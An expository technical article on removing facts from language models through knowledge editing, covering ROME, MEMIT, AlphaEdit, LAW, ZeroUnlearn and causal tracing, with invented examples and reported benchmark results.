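# Removing Specific Facts from Language Models by Knowledge Editing, and Why Results Differ by Kind of Information

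## What a fact in a language model is, and what removing it means

Knowledge editing is a family of techniques that change what a trained language model answers about a chosen fact without retraining the model. Researchers developed it mainly to correct or update facts, but they also use it to delete them. In that case, the edit either replaces the answer with a refusal or makes the answer so unlikely that the model stops producing it. A private person may want a chatbot to stop giving out their address, a publisher may object to a model that recites its novels, and a developer may want a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon. Editing is one approach to machine unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain material.

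Whether an edit removes anything depends on what a fact in a model is, and that is less obvious than it sounds.

### How a model produces a fact

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which may be a word or a piece of one. To produce a longer answer, the system picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Training adjusts the model's billions of weights so that the tokens that actually came next in a huge body of text receive higher probabilities.

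Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each word of the prompt enters as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. This vector is a running state, and every layer adds something to it. A layer has two parts. Its attention block moves information between positions, so that the state at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is in" can pick up what has gathered at "Tower". Its feed-forward block then works on each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling, the state after layer $l$ is

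$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

where $a_l$ is the contribution of attention and $m_l$ that of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the state into one score for each word in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

Since all layers write into the same running state, a researcher can apply the output matrix to the state of a middle layer and get a ranking of next words. This technique is called the logit lens ("logits" are the raw scores). The ranking is rough, because training fitted the output matrix to the final states and not to the middle ones, but it is useful for checking a deletion. An edited model may answer "I don't know" while "Paris" still ranks near the top in a middle layer.

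In a language model, the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris is a tendency to give "Paris" a high probability after many different prompts about where the tower is. The model has no separate record for the tower. The editing literature writes the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (Eiffel Tower, is in, Paris), but the triple is the researcher's notation. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), by a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, says that nobody can therefore cleanly find and delete a particular piece of information in a model's weights, as one would delete a row from a database.

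### A new answer, or no answer

*Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the definitions of editing and unlearning. Let $f_0$ be the original model, $f$ the changed one, and $y$ the old answer to a prompt $x$. For every targeted prompt, editing requires that $f(x) = y^*$, a specific new answer, while unlearning requires only that $f(x) \neq y$. Both require that $f(x) = f_0(x)$ for all other prompts.

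The unlearning condition rules out one answer but doesn't specify a replacement. Li and colleagues use an "empty" answer, in practice a sentence such as "I don't know", which makes unlearning an ordinary edit whose new answer is a refusal. They reason that a successfully unlearned model should respond as the original would to a question about something outside its training data, and developers usually train chat models to admit ignorance in such cases. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists two alternatives to refusal: lowering the probability of text about the target, and training the model to give a false answer instead.

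Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object to calling any of this unlearning. They argue that an edit overwrites a response but leaves the influence of the training data in place. They add that a model trained without the data might make a plausible wrong guess instead of refusing, so a reliable refusal can be a sign that the model differs from one that never had the information. This objection is hard to answer if the claim is about the influence of data, but it matters much less to someone who only wants the model not to give the answer.

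### Four kinds of target

The things people want removed are not the same sort of object, which a few invented examples make clear.

Suppose a model completes "Lake Orven lies in" with "Norway". This encyclopaedic fact is a single association between a name and a word that the model often uses in other contexts. Other facts depend on it, such as the language on the lake's signposts, so anyone who deletes the association must decide whether to delete those facts too. Yoon and colleagues raise the same problem with a real example, asking whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France.

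Suppose the training data contained the phone number of one Marta Kellner, 555-0147. Nothing about Kellner makes one final digit more likely than another, so the model can give the number only if it has memorised it or guesses luckily. This seems to make the number a more clearly defined target for removal. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, call privacy the most viable application of unlearning because it concerns specific, identifiable data points. Bogen and colleagues are more cautious, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could still generate Kellner's number after every document containing it had been removed from the training data. The model could also infer something private about her, such as her health, from details in the prompt and patterns it learned from similar people.

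Hazardous knowledge has no single string or association to target. For example, making veridin, an invented poison, would require knowing what to obtain, how to carry out the steps and how to recognise when one has failed, and most of that is ordinary chemistry. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, which is typically localised, from capabilities, which arise when many pieces of knowledge combine and which a model may rebuild from harmless parts. Bogen and colleagues point out that high-school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, but that deleting it would be absurd. An editor who works with triples has to choose a list of facts to represent the domain, which requires judging where the danger lies.

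A copyrighted passage, finally, is a long sequence of words. Say a model can recite the first 300 words of an invented novel, *The Ferryman's Ledger*. The probability it gives to that page is a product of 300 factors,

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{300} p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and spoiling one factor interrupts the recitation at one place. A user who types in the next few words may be able to restart it further down the page. The information in the passage is not the target here. As Bogen and colleagues explain, US copyright protects expression and not the ideas or facts that it conveys. It also reaches beyond word-for-word copies to "substantially similar" ones, a test that no program can apply comprehensively, so a check for verbatim memorisation (the ability to reproduce a training passage word for word) covers only the narrowest part of the legal question.

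### Three standards of removal

A claim that a fact is gone can mean at least three things. Under the weakest standard, the output standard, the model no longer states the fact when prompted in ordinary ways. A model can meet this standard even if the fact is only suppressed and remains in its weights. Under a recovery standard, nobody can get the fact back by rewording the question, reading internal states or training the model a little further. Evidence that a model meets this standard is always provisional, because it covers only the recovery tests people have tried. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) describes the underlying ideal as weights that share almost no information with the removed data, which is easy to state but much harder to measure. Under the strongest standard, the retraining standard, the model matches one trained from scratch without the material.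 *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a similar set of standards, but its middle one is a reduced influence on internal representations.

Yoon and colleagues give the retraining standard its exact form. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the items to be removed. Training involves chance, so what one compares is the distribution of models that each procedure would yield. Write $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ for the distribution after unlearning and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$ for the distribution after retraining on $D$ without $F$. Exact unlearning requires the two to be equal. Approximate unlearning requires

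$$\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)) \leq \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance and some tolerance $\tau$. The distance may concern the weights themselves or only the model's behaviour.

Calling the retraining standard "strongest" needs a qualification, because a model can meet it and still fail the output standard. If someone removes one article about Lake Orven and ten others remain, a properly retrained model will still answer "Norway", and by this definition it should. To make the answer disappear, $F$ would have to include every document that states or implies the fact. Compiling that list is hard for a well-known fact and easier for a phone number that appeared once. For a hazardous domain, it is unclear what the list would contain.

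Retraining a large model also takes too much compute to be practical, so experimenters often fine-tune a model on invented facts, meaning that they train it a little further on them, and then try to remove those facts. They can compare the result with the model from before the fine-tuning, or with one fine-tuned without the forget set, and either reference takes little compute to produce. No such reference usually exists for pretrained knowledge, which a model acquired in its main training. Yoon and colleagues examined four common benchmarks and found a retrained reference in TOFU, which uses invented authors, and in MUSE, which includes verbatim memorisation, but none in RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, or in WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge. Tests on different kinds of information therefore apply different standards, which affects any comparison of their scores.

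Different motives for deletion also call for different standards, and European privacy law alone offers support for more than one. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased, but how it applies to trained models is still under debate. If the complaint is that a company trained on someone's data without consent, retraining answers it most directly. If the worry is disclosure, the recovery standard fits better, and regulators have set a comparable bar for anonymity. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe, accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. It treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining such data, whether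 directly from the model or through queries, is "insignificant", given "all the means reasonably likely to be used". The opinion doesn't address erasure requests, so applying its test to deletion is an inference. The output standard has support too. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice under which Google had to suppress certain search results without necessarily deleting the stored data.

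Safety seems to require the recovery standard. Barez and colleagues want assurance that the knowledge stays out of reach under adversarial pressure and in new contexts, but in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) suggest that suppressing outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge. Much depends on access to the model, because a company that runs it behind its own interface can add filters, whereas anyone who downloads published weights can train them further. Matching a model retrained without the listed documents would provide little assurance of safety, since that model might still work out the dangerous steps from harmless ones.

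For copyright in the United States, the output standard appears to cover complaints about what a model produces. Bogen and colleagues think courts could accept suppression if convinced by the evidence that it works. A complaint about the training itself would point towards retraining. Bogen and colleagues warn against using a retrained model to prove that a disputed output did not come from a particular book, because copies and derivative works often remain in the data, and two training runs on identical data can produce different outputs.

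### How tests score a removal

Most experiments score an edit on three criteria, whose names vary. Efficacy is whether the target is gone for the prompt used in the edit. Li and colleagues call this reliability, and *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for unlearning methods, calls it effectiveness. Generalisation is whether the target is also gone for rewordings of that prompt. Locality is whether everything else is unchanged, which experimenters check on a retain set, a sample of items that must survive. If the edit used the prompt "Lake Orven lies in", efficacy is tested with that prompt, generalisation with "Which country is Lake Orven in?", and locality with prompts about other lakes and Norway and with tests of the model's general competence.

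The criteria have to be considered together, because a model that outputs only gibberish has perfect efficacy and perfect generalisation. The boundary between generalisation and locality is partly a matter of choice. In the example of Paris and the Eiffel Tower, the entailed statement counts towards generalisation if we think it ought to change, and towards locality otherwise. A lower score on the forget set is not always better. Yoon and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still give partly correct answers, while a blanket refusal pushes the overlap with the correct answer towards zero and so further from the retrained model's result.

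### The gradient-based baselines

Editing experiments usually include gradient-based unlearning methods for comparison. These methods train the model further to lower the probability of the forget set, usually without restricting the change to a specific location in the weights. Four such methods recur in the literature, and Ren and colleagues give formulas for all of them.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by minimising $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the forget set, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns to the unwanted answer $y$ given prompt $x$. The logarithm has no lower limit, so the objective has no minimum at which training would stop, and continuing can severely damage the rest of the model.

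Gradient difference raises the loss on the forget set while continuing ordinary training on the retain set. A factor $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) pushes down the probability of an unwanted answer less strongly as that probability falls. Let $r$ be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. The loss for one example simplifies to $\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + r^\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant. At the start, when $r = 1$, the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, it drops to about 2 per cent of that strength once the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value.

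Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's running state rather than its output. At a chosen layer, it trains the model so that text from the forget set produces a state close to a fixed random vector, while text from the retain set produces the same state as before. Later layers then receive noise instead of information about the hazardous topic.

Researchers disagree about what these methods achieve. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as suppression, but acknowledge that no theory guarantees that gradient ascent removes anything. Yoon and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as suppression and RMU as obfuscation.

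## How a localised edit is computed

A localised edit changes only the one or few weight matrices where researchers believe the target fact is stored. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method for calculating such an edit, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They built it to test a theory about how models store facts, and it edits one fact at a time. Many later methods, including some designed for deletion, keep its basic idea and change a single step.

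### A matrix as a memory

A feed-forward block contains two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The first matrix and the function turn the running state into a longer vector $k$. The second matrix, $W$, turns $k$ into the block's contribution to the running state, $m = Wk$. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a memory in which $k$ is a key and $m$ is the value stored under it. All the pairs share the same numbers in $W$, rather than having separate cells as in a lookup table, so changing the value for one key usually changes the values for other keys.

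Put all the keys that the matrix has to handle into the columns of a matrix $K$, and their values into the columns of $V$. The theory assumes that $W$ makes the total squared error $\|WK - V\|^2$ as small as possible, which implies

$$WC = VK^\top, \qquad C = KK^\top$$

ROME needs only $C$, the uncentred covariance of ordinary keys, rather than the full lists $K$ and $V$, which nobody has. $C$ measures how strongly these keys point in each direction. Running a sample of Wikipedia text through the model gives an estimate of it.

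### Choosing the key and the value

The first step is to choose which layer to edit. Meng and colleagues did this by causal tracing. They corrupted the subject's name in a prompt, then restored internal states one at a time to see which brought the answer back. The results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, but whether the choice of location matters for editing is a separate question.

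Suppose we want to edit the invented fact that Lake Orven lies in Norway. To get its key $k_*$, the editor runs text ending in "Lake Orven" through the model and records the vector that enters $W$ at the last token. Earlier words influence this vector, so ROME averages it over 50 short random texts placed in front of the name.

In the models that ROME edits, the state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. "Lake Orven lies in" and "Lake Orven can be found in" therefore produce the same key, and so does "Lake Orven is deepest at". The key identifies only the lake, so its value has to work for every question about it.

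The value $v_*$ comes from an optimisation that leaves the weights untouched. The editor runs the model with a trial vector $z$ in place of the block's output at the end of the name, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log P_z(o^* \mid p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p') \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

averaged over the random prefixes. Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $o^*$ is the new answer and $p$ is the prompt "Lake Orven lies in". The first term makes the new answer likely. The second, a measure of distance between two probability distributions, penalises any change in what the model predicts after $p'$, "Lake Orven is a". This helps to keep Orven a lake, but offers no direct protection to its depth or the language on its signposts.

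### The rank-one update

ROME now looks for a new matrix $W'$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly, while keeping the error on the old pairs as small as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint. Using a vector $\Lambda$ of Lagrange multipliers, the condition for the minimum is

$$W'C = VK^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the earlier equation $WC = VK^\top$ leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, and assuming that it has an inverse,

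$$W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

where the expression for $\Lambda$ follows from requiring $W'k_* = v_*$. The added matrix is a column multiplied by a row, which gives it rank one and the method its name.

The formula also determines what happens to every other key $k$:

$$(W' - W)k = s(k)\,(v_* - Wk_*), \qquad s(k) = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

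Every key receives the same change in its output, multiplied by its own share $s(k)$. The target's share is 1.

In a constructed example with two-number keys, let $C$ be the identity matrix and let $k_* = (1, 0)$, so that a key's share of the change is its first number. A second key, $(0.8, 0.6)$, then receives 80 per cent of the change. This is damage if the key belongs to a neighbouring lake and success if it comes from a rewording of the question about Lake Orven, but the formula gives the same share in both cases. Another rewording, whose key overlaps with the target's by 0.3, receives 30 per cent, which may be too little to change the answer. Generalisation and locality therefore depend on the same number, the key's share, measured on different keys.

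The matrix $C$ partly protects keys that are common in ordinary text. Suppose $(0.8, 0.6)$ is such a key, and $C$ is the identity plus four times the outer product of this key with itself. The key's share of the change then falls from 80 to 33 per cent, and the update becomes 1.27 times as large. The smaller share helps if the key belongs to another lake but hurts if it belongs to a rewording.

Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so only experiments can show how they overlap. Meng and colleagues created CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to write into a model, and tested ROME on 7,500 of them with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one for practically all edited prompts and for 96.4 per cent of rewordings. On prompts about similar subjects that shared the original answer, the true answer was still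 more probable in 75.4 per cent of cases, compared with 78.1 per cent before the edit. The keys for most rewordings evidently lay close to the target key, and those for most similar subjects lay further away. This standard is lower than the one for deletion, because an edit counts as a success once the new answer is more probable than the old one, which may still rank second.

### Many facts and several layers

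Repeated edits accumulate. *Model Editing at Scale*, to use the short form of *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), describes how successive ROME edits gradually disturbed other facts until the model abruptly collapsed. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced a method known as MEMIT, which calculates one update for a whole batch of facts. With the new keys in the columns of $\hat{K}$ and the required changes in output in the columns of $R$, the update to a layer is

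$$\Delta = R\hat{K}^\top (C + \hat{K}\hat{K}^\top)^{-1}$$

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new value as an exact requirement, while MEMIT includes it in the least-squares error. MEMIT can therefore miss its target slightly, but it disturbs ordinary keys less. In the two-number example, with the identity as $C$, the formula would deliver only half of the intended change even at $k_*$. In practice, the editor scales $C$ by an adjustable factor to set the balance. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* shows this compromise. ROME's efficacy stayed at 100 per cent until the collapse, while MEMIT's was slightly lower, but MEMIT had a much longer period of gradual forgetting.

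MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. It first finds the running state at the highest layer in the chosen range that would produce the new answer. Then, starting from the lowest layer, it edits each layer to close part of the gap between the current state and that target. With six layers, the lowest closes a sixth of the gap, the next closes a fifth of what remains, and the highest closes whatever is left. MEMIT has to recalculate the keys at each step, because a change in one layer alters the inputs to the layers above.

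For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) gives the usual range as layers 3 to 8 and estimates $C$ from 100,000 text samples. Editing 10,000 facts took about nine hours. *CoME* (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the same model after 10,000 CounterFact edits. With MEMIT, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 98.9 per cent of edited prompts and 88.6 per cent of rewordings, but the score for neighbouring facts fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. ROME scored about 50 per cent on all three measures, no better than choosing at random between the old and new answers.

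### Protecting other keys exactly

MEMIT reduces the disturbance to ordinary keys without eliminating it. AlphaEdit, a later refinement, restricts the update to directions in which the preserved keys have no component. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang et al., 2026) sets out the mathematics for a deletion method that uses the same restriction. Let the columns of $K_0$ be the preserved keys, and let $P$ be the matrix that projects any vector onto the directions in which $K_0K_0^\top$ is zero. Then $PK_0 = 0$, so an update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the output for every preserved key unchanged.

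In the example, protecting $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves only the perpendicular direction, $(0.6, -0.8)$, for the update. The target key has a component of 0.6 along that direction, so the update must be $1/0.6$, or about 1.67, times as large to have its full effect on the target. The table shows the share of the change that each key receives.

| Key | $C$ is the identity | $C$ gives extra weight to (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) protected exactly |
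|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the target | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 80% | 33% | 0% |
| (0.3, 0.954) | 30% | −45% | −97% |
| Relative size of the update | 1 | 1.27 | 1.67 |

The third key is unprotected, and the stricter edit pushes its output almost as far as the target's, in the opposite direction. The two-dimensional example exaggerates this effect, because a real layer has far more dimensions in which to avoid such collisions. Even there, the guarantee covers only the preserved keys and combinations of them. If the protected key had belonged to a rewording of the target question, the deletion would not affect that rewording. A large and varied sample of keys may also leave no direction completely empty, in which case an editor has to treat nearly empty directions as empty and accept approximate protection.

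### Turning an edit into a deletion

This algebra is the same whether or not the new answer is informative. To delete a fact, an editor can keep the key and the update formula and change what the value is optimised to produce.

Li and colleagues, who use refusals as the target, found that randomly assigned stock refusals led to answers that could be misleading or fail to mention the subject, and that carried over poorly to rewordings. They instead had the model write a refusal for each question before the edit, so that the refusal for a question about Lake Orven would name the lake. Because many questions can share one refusal, they also joined several questions into one and edited them together. This "query merging" made ROME and MEMIT usable on longer lists of deletions. Because the key for Lake Orven retrieves the same value for every question about the lake, a model that learns to refuse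 the question about its country may also refuse the one about its depth.

Another option is a dummy word, or the special token that ends a text, which makes the model stop where the answer should be. A wrong answer such as "Sweden" keeps the text fluent but replaces a fact with a falsehood. An editor can also aim for a flat distribution by replacing the term that rewards a new answer with one that rewards equal probabilities for all words. No answer then stands out, but a model that doesn't know where a lake is would usually still favour the names of countries over verbs and punctuation.

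Lin and colleagues compared three neutral targets when removing 50 facts from Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter model. On CounterFact, the average probability of the old answer fell to 0.4 per cent with the end-of-text token, 1.0 per cent with "I don't know." and 0.2 per cent with "Hello." On ZsRE, a dataset of factual questions, it ended at about 27 or 28 per cent with all three. The choice of target barely affected the old answer's final probability, though it does affect what a user sees.

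All these targets specify the new answer but do little to specify what should be removed. Jung and colleagues argue that ordinary editing leaves old and new knowledge side by side, and their method, CoME, tries to subtract the old. It runs the value optimisation a second time, aiming for the old answer. From this second result it removes the part shared with the first, which is supposed to carry general language ability. It then subtracts a portion of the remainder from the new target, changing only the 20 per cent of components that the subtraction affects most. In the GPT-J experiment, adding CoME to MEMIT raised success on rewordings from 88.6 to 91.1 per cent, while the score for neighbouring facts fell from 73.7 to 73.2. The gain is small, and the experiment measured the new answer's success, which is only indirect evidence that the old one has gone.

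### Methods built for removal

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Scale Knowledge Washing*, object that an end-of-text edit still writes new associations into a matrix with limited capacity. Their alternative, LAW, specifies no new answer. If $K_w$ contains the keys of the facts to remove, LAW seeks the change $\Delta$ that solves

$$\max_\Delta \|\Delta K_w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\|\Delta K\|^2}{\|K\|^2} \leq \beta$$

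LAW changes the outputs for the target keys as much as possible while keeping changes to the outputs for ordinary keys within a budget $\beta$. It also takes its keys from a different position in the prompt. For "ChatGPT is developed by", it uses the vector at "by", where the model has processed both the subject and the relation. Before changing each layer, LAW checks which facts the model still answers correctly and concentrates on those.

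Wang and colleagues assembled 332,036 facts from Wikipedia, of which GPT-J answered 40,182 correctly. It still answered 13.9 per cent of those correctly after LAW, compared with 25.4 per cent after MEMIT with an end-of-text target. Average accuracy on three language and reasoning tests fell from 65.6 per cent to 63.9 per cent with LAW and 64.4 per cent with MEMIT. On CounterFact, GPT-J knew 5,702 facts and still answered 3.1 per cent of them correctly after LAW and 20.6 per cent after MEMIT. A fact counts as gone if the answer doesn't appear in the next ten tokens, so these results meet the output standard but don't test whether the facts can be recovered.

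LAW also depends heavily on MEMIT, whose solution it uses as a starting point, so it is probably best understood as a way of strengthening a MEMIT edit. When Wang and colleagues started from random numbers instead, GPT-2 XL still answered 88 per cent of the ZsRE facts it had known. They suspect that the optimisation gets stuck in poor solutions. The objective may also contribute, because it measures the total disturbance and not the disturbance of each fact. The total is largest when the edit uses the whole budget on the one direction in key space where it has the most effect, which can leave facts with different keys almost unchanged.

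ZeroUnlearn, the method of Lin and colleagues, works on the outputs instead. It collects the layer's old outputs for the target facts and constructs a projection $P$ that removes any component along them. The new matrix has the form

$$W' = P\tilde{D}W$$

where the method chooses $\tilde{D}$ to send the target keys towards a neutral output and keep ordinary keys close to their old values. Lin and colleagues reason that 50 facts take away at most 50 directions out of thousands, so the loss to the model should be small.

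But the projection applies to every key. If the old output for Lake Orven pointed partly towards "Norway", the outputs for other Norwegian lakes lose that component as well. CounterFact tests this well because its neighbouring subjects share the target's original answer. When ZeroUnlearn removed 50 facts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the average probability of the old answer fell from 14.4 per cent to zero, and from 14.1 to 2.2 per cent on rewordings. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 12.8 to 9.4 per cent. AlphaEdit did almost as well on the targets, at 0.6 and 2.6 per cent, but left accuracy on neighbouring facts at 12.5 per cent.

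For larger batches, Lin and colleagues use a variant that adds a change to the weights. It protects ordinary keys in the same way as AlphaEdit, but penalises similarity to the old outputs instead of ruling it out. With 1,000 CounterFact facts on Llama 3.2, the variant cut the old answer's probability from 22.1 per cent to zero, and from 19.6 to 5.1 per cent on reworded prompts. AlphaEdit cut these probabilities to 1.4 and 10.2 per cent. Accuracy on neighbours fell from 20.6 per cent to 12.4 per cent with the variant and to 15.7 per cent with AlphaEdit.

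ZeroUnlearn was much less effective on questions. With 50 ZsRE facts on Qwen 3, the old answer's probability fell only from 30.6 to 25.4 per cent. On the first level of RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge, it fell from 39.7 to 35.7 per cent on Llama 3.2. All three datasets contain encyclopaedic facts, so the type of information cannot explain a gap this wide. ZeroUnlearn may do better on CounterFact partly because the prompts are unfinished statements that stop just before a short answer, the format for which Meng and colleagues designed ROME. The experiments don't separate the effect of the format from that of other differences between the datasets.

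Lin and colleagues also plotted the edited layer's outputs in two dimensions. After MEMIT and AlphaEdit, the outputs for the target facts overlapped heavily with the originals, while ZeroUnlearn's outputs formed a separate cluster. The researchers interpret this separation as evidence that the information is gone. It suggests that the layer now produces different outputs for those facts, but other layers may still store them.

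### Edits stored beside the weights

GRACE and WISE do not overwrite the original weights. GRACE keeps a codebook of keys and values that intercepts targeted queries while the model runs and overrides the model's usual prediction. WISE stores its edits in a side memory, a separate set of parameters. Both allow edits to accumulate over a long period, which is difficult for ROME. Jung and colleagues note that methods such as GRACE need extra memory that grows with the number of edits.

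When used for deletion, this design can only suppress a fact, because anyone who has the original weights can run the model without the codebook or side memory. WISE's strong scores in the deletion tests by Li and colleagues therefore matter only where a company keeps those weights private.

### What the algebra leaves open

ROME's equation guarantees that the edited matrix returns the value $v_*$ for the key $k_*$. This guarantee covers one vector, at one position in the text and in one layer. The edit's other effects depend on how the model uses that layer.

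Other prompts may produce different keys. For example, a question that describes Lake Orven without naming it may produce a key that isn't close to the edited one. An edit also doesn't necessarily work in reverse. Meng and colleagues found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" required separate edits.

Other layers still add to the running state. ROME optimises $v_*$ with all of them in place, so the new value only has to outweigh whatever they contribute in favour of "Norway". The edited model can therefore refuse correctly even if much of the old information survives elsewhere.

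Attention can also bring in information from an unedited position. Meng and colleagues observed that the last token of a name is not always the most important one. When GPT-2 XL recalled who makes Windows Media Player, the important lookup happened at "Windows", and part of the information seemed to pass through attention at "Media". An edit at "Player" would leave both the lookup and this attention pathway in place.

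### Which information fits

The calculation assumes a subject that the editor can name and a short answer that follows from it. Encyclopaedic facts fit this form well, although removing one does not remove everything it implies.

A localised edit is less suited to removing Marta Kellner's phone number. The edit can use her name as the key and store a new value that makes the first digits unlikely. But if a user types "555-0", those digits are already in the prompt, and the model may complete the rest from states later in the text, which an edit at her name affects only through attention. If the training document printed the number beneath a postal address, the model may have learned to produce it after the address, in which case her name would be the wrong place to edit.

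If an editor represented the instructions for making veridin as triples, many of the keys would belong to ordinary chemicals and techniques. The model also uses the values for those keys to answer harmless questions, but requiring the edit to preserve them exactly would make them impossible to change.

A passage from *The Ferryman's Ledger* fits the assumption even less well, because it involves 300 separate predictions. LAW's choice of key would be the easiest to adapt, since every position in a text has a last word that can supply the key. Wang and colleagues tested only facts written as triples and expect removal from plain text to be harder.

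## Experiments on where facts are stored and whether that predicts a good edit

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layer that ROME edits, reasoning that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Experiments since 2023 have mostly found no advantage to editing at the traced location when they check what the edited model answers, though a few have found one when they check whether the old answer comes back.

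### Tracing one prompt

Causal tracing runs the same prompt three times. An example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while the researcher saves the running state for each word at every layer.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's name before they enter the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's ordinary input vectors, enough to hide which landmark the prompt is about. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3 to 0.1 per cent on a nearly identical prompt.

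The third run keeps the noise but restores one clean state, at one word and one layer, and lets the model compute everything after that point from the mixture. If the probability of "Seattle" rises, the restored state carried information about the answer. Write $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ for the probability of the correct answer in the clean run, the corrupted run and the run that restores state $h$. Then

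$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" from 0.1 to 46.2 per cent, that state's indirect effect would be 46.1 points, half of the total effect. Repeating the third run for every word and layer produces a map of these effects. To study the feed-forward blocks separately, researchers restore only those blocks' contributions, usually in several adjacent layers at once. This makes the map less precise, because with a window of five layers, the score for layer 10 reflects the combined contribution of layers 8 to 12.

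Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, where the average total effect was 18.6 points. The end of the prompt stood out in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to produce the answer there. The last token of the subject's name also stood out in the middle layers, where restoring the state at layer 15 brought back 8.7 points on average. Feed-forward contributions at this second site peaked at 6.6 points and attention contributions at 1.6.

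The researchers also tested whether the feed-forward blocks help produce the fact or only pass information along. They restored a clean state but froze the feed-forward blocks at that word in their corrupted condition. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring states in higher layers kept most of its effect. A clean state low in the model apparently helps only because the middle feed-forward blocks turn it into information the model can use.

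From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle feed-forward blocks receive a state that identifies the subject and add its remembered properties, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing identifies a range of layers and a position in the text, but there is no reason to expect it to pick the best single layer for a particular fact.

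The other early claim, made by Damai Dai and colleagues in 2022, was that individual "knowledge neurons", single entries of a feed-forward block's key vector, express particular facts. As evidence, they showed that turning these neurons up or down changed the model's expression of the fact. Hase and colleagues point out that such experiments show that a component can influence an answer, but not whether changing a different component would work just as well. *LACUNA* also cites evidence that the neurons found by attribution methods are largely shared between different memorised sequences.

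### Predicting success one fact at a time

Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only on averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared them for each fact separately. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit at layer 17 should work better for facts with strong traces there than for facts with weak ones.

The researchers used GPT-J and 652 CounterFact facts that the model could already complete. Many of the traces peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of layers 4 to 9 that editors had been using. The researchers then applied ROME to each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so raising the probability from 10 to 55 per cent would score 0.5.

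At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in the score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

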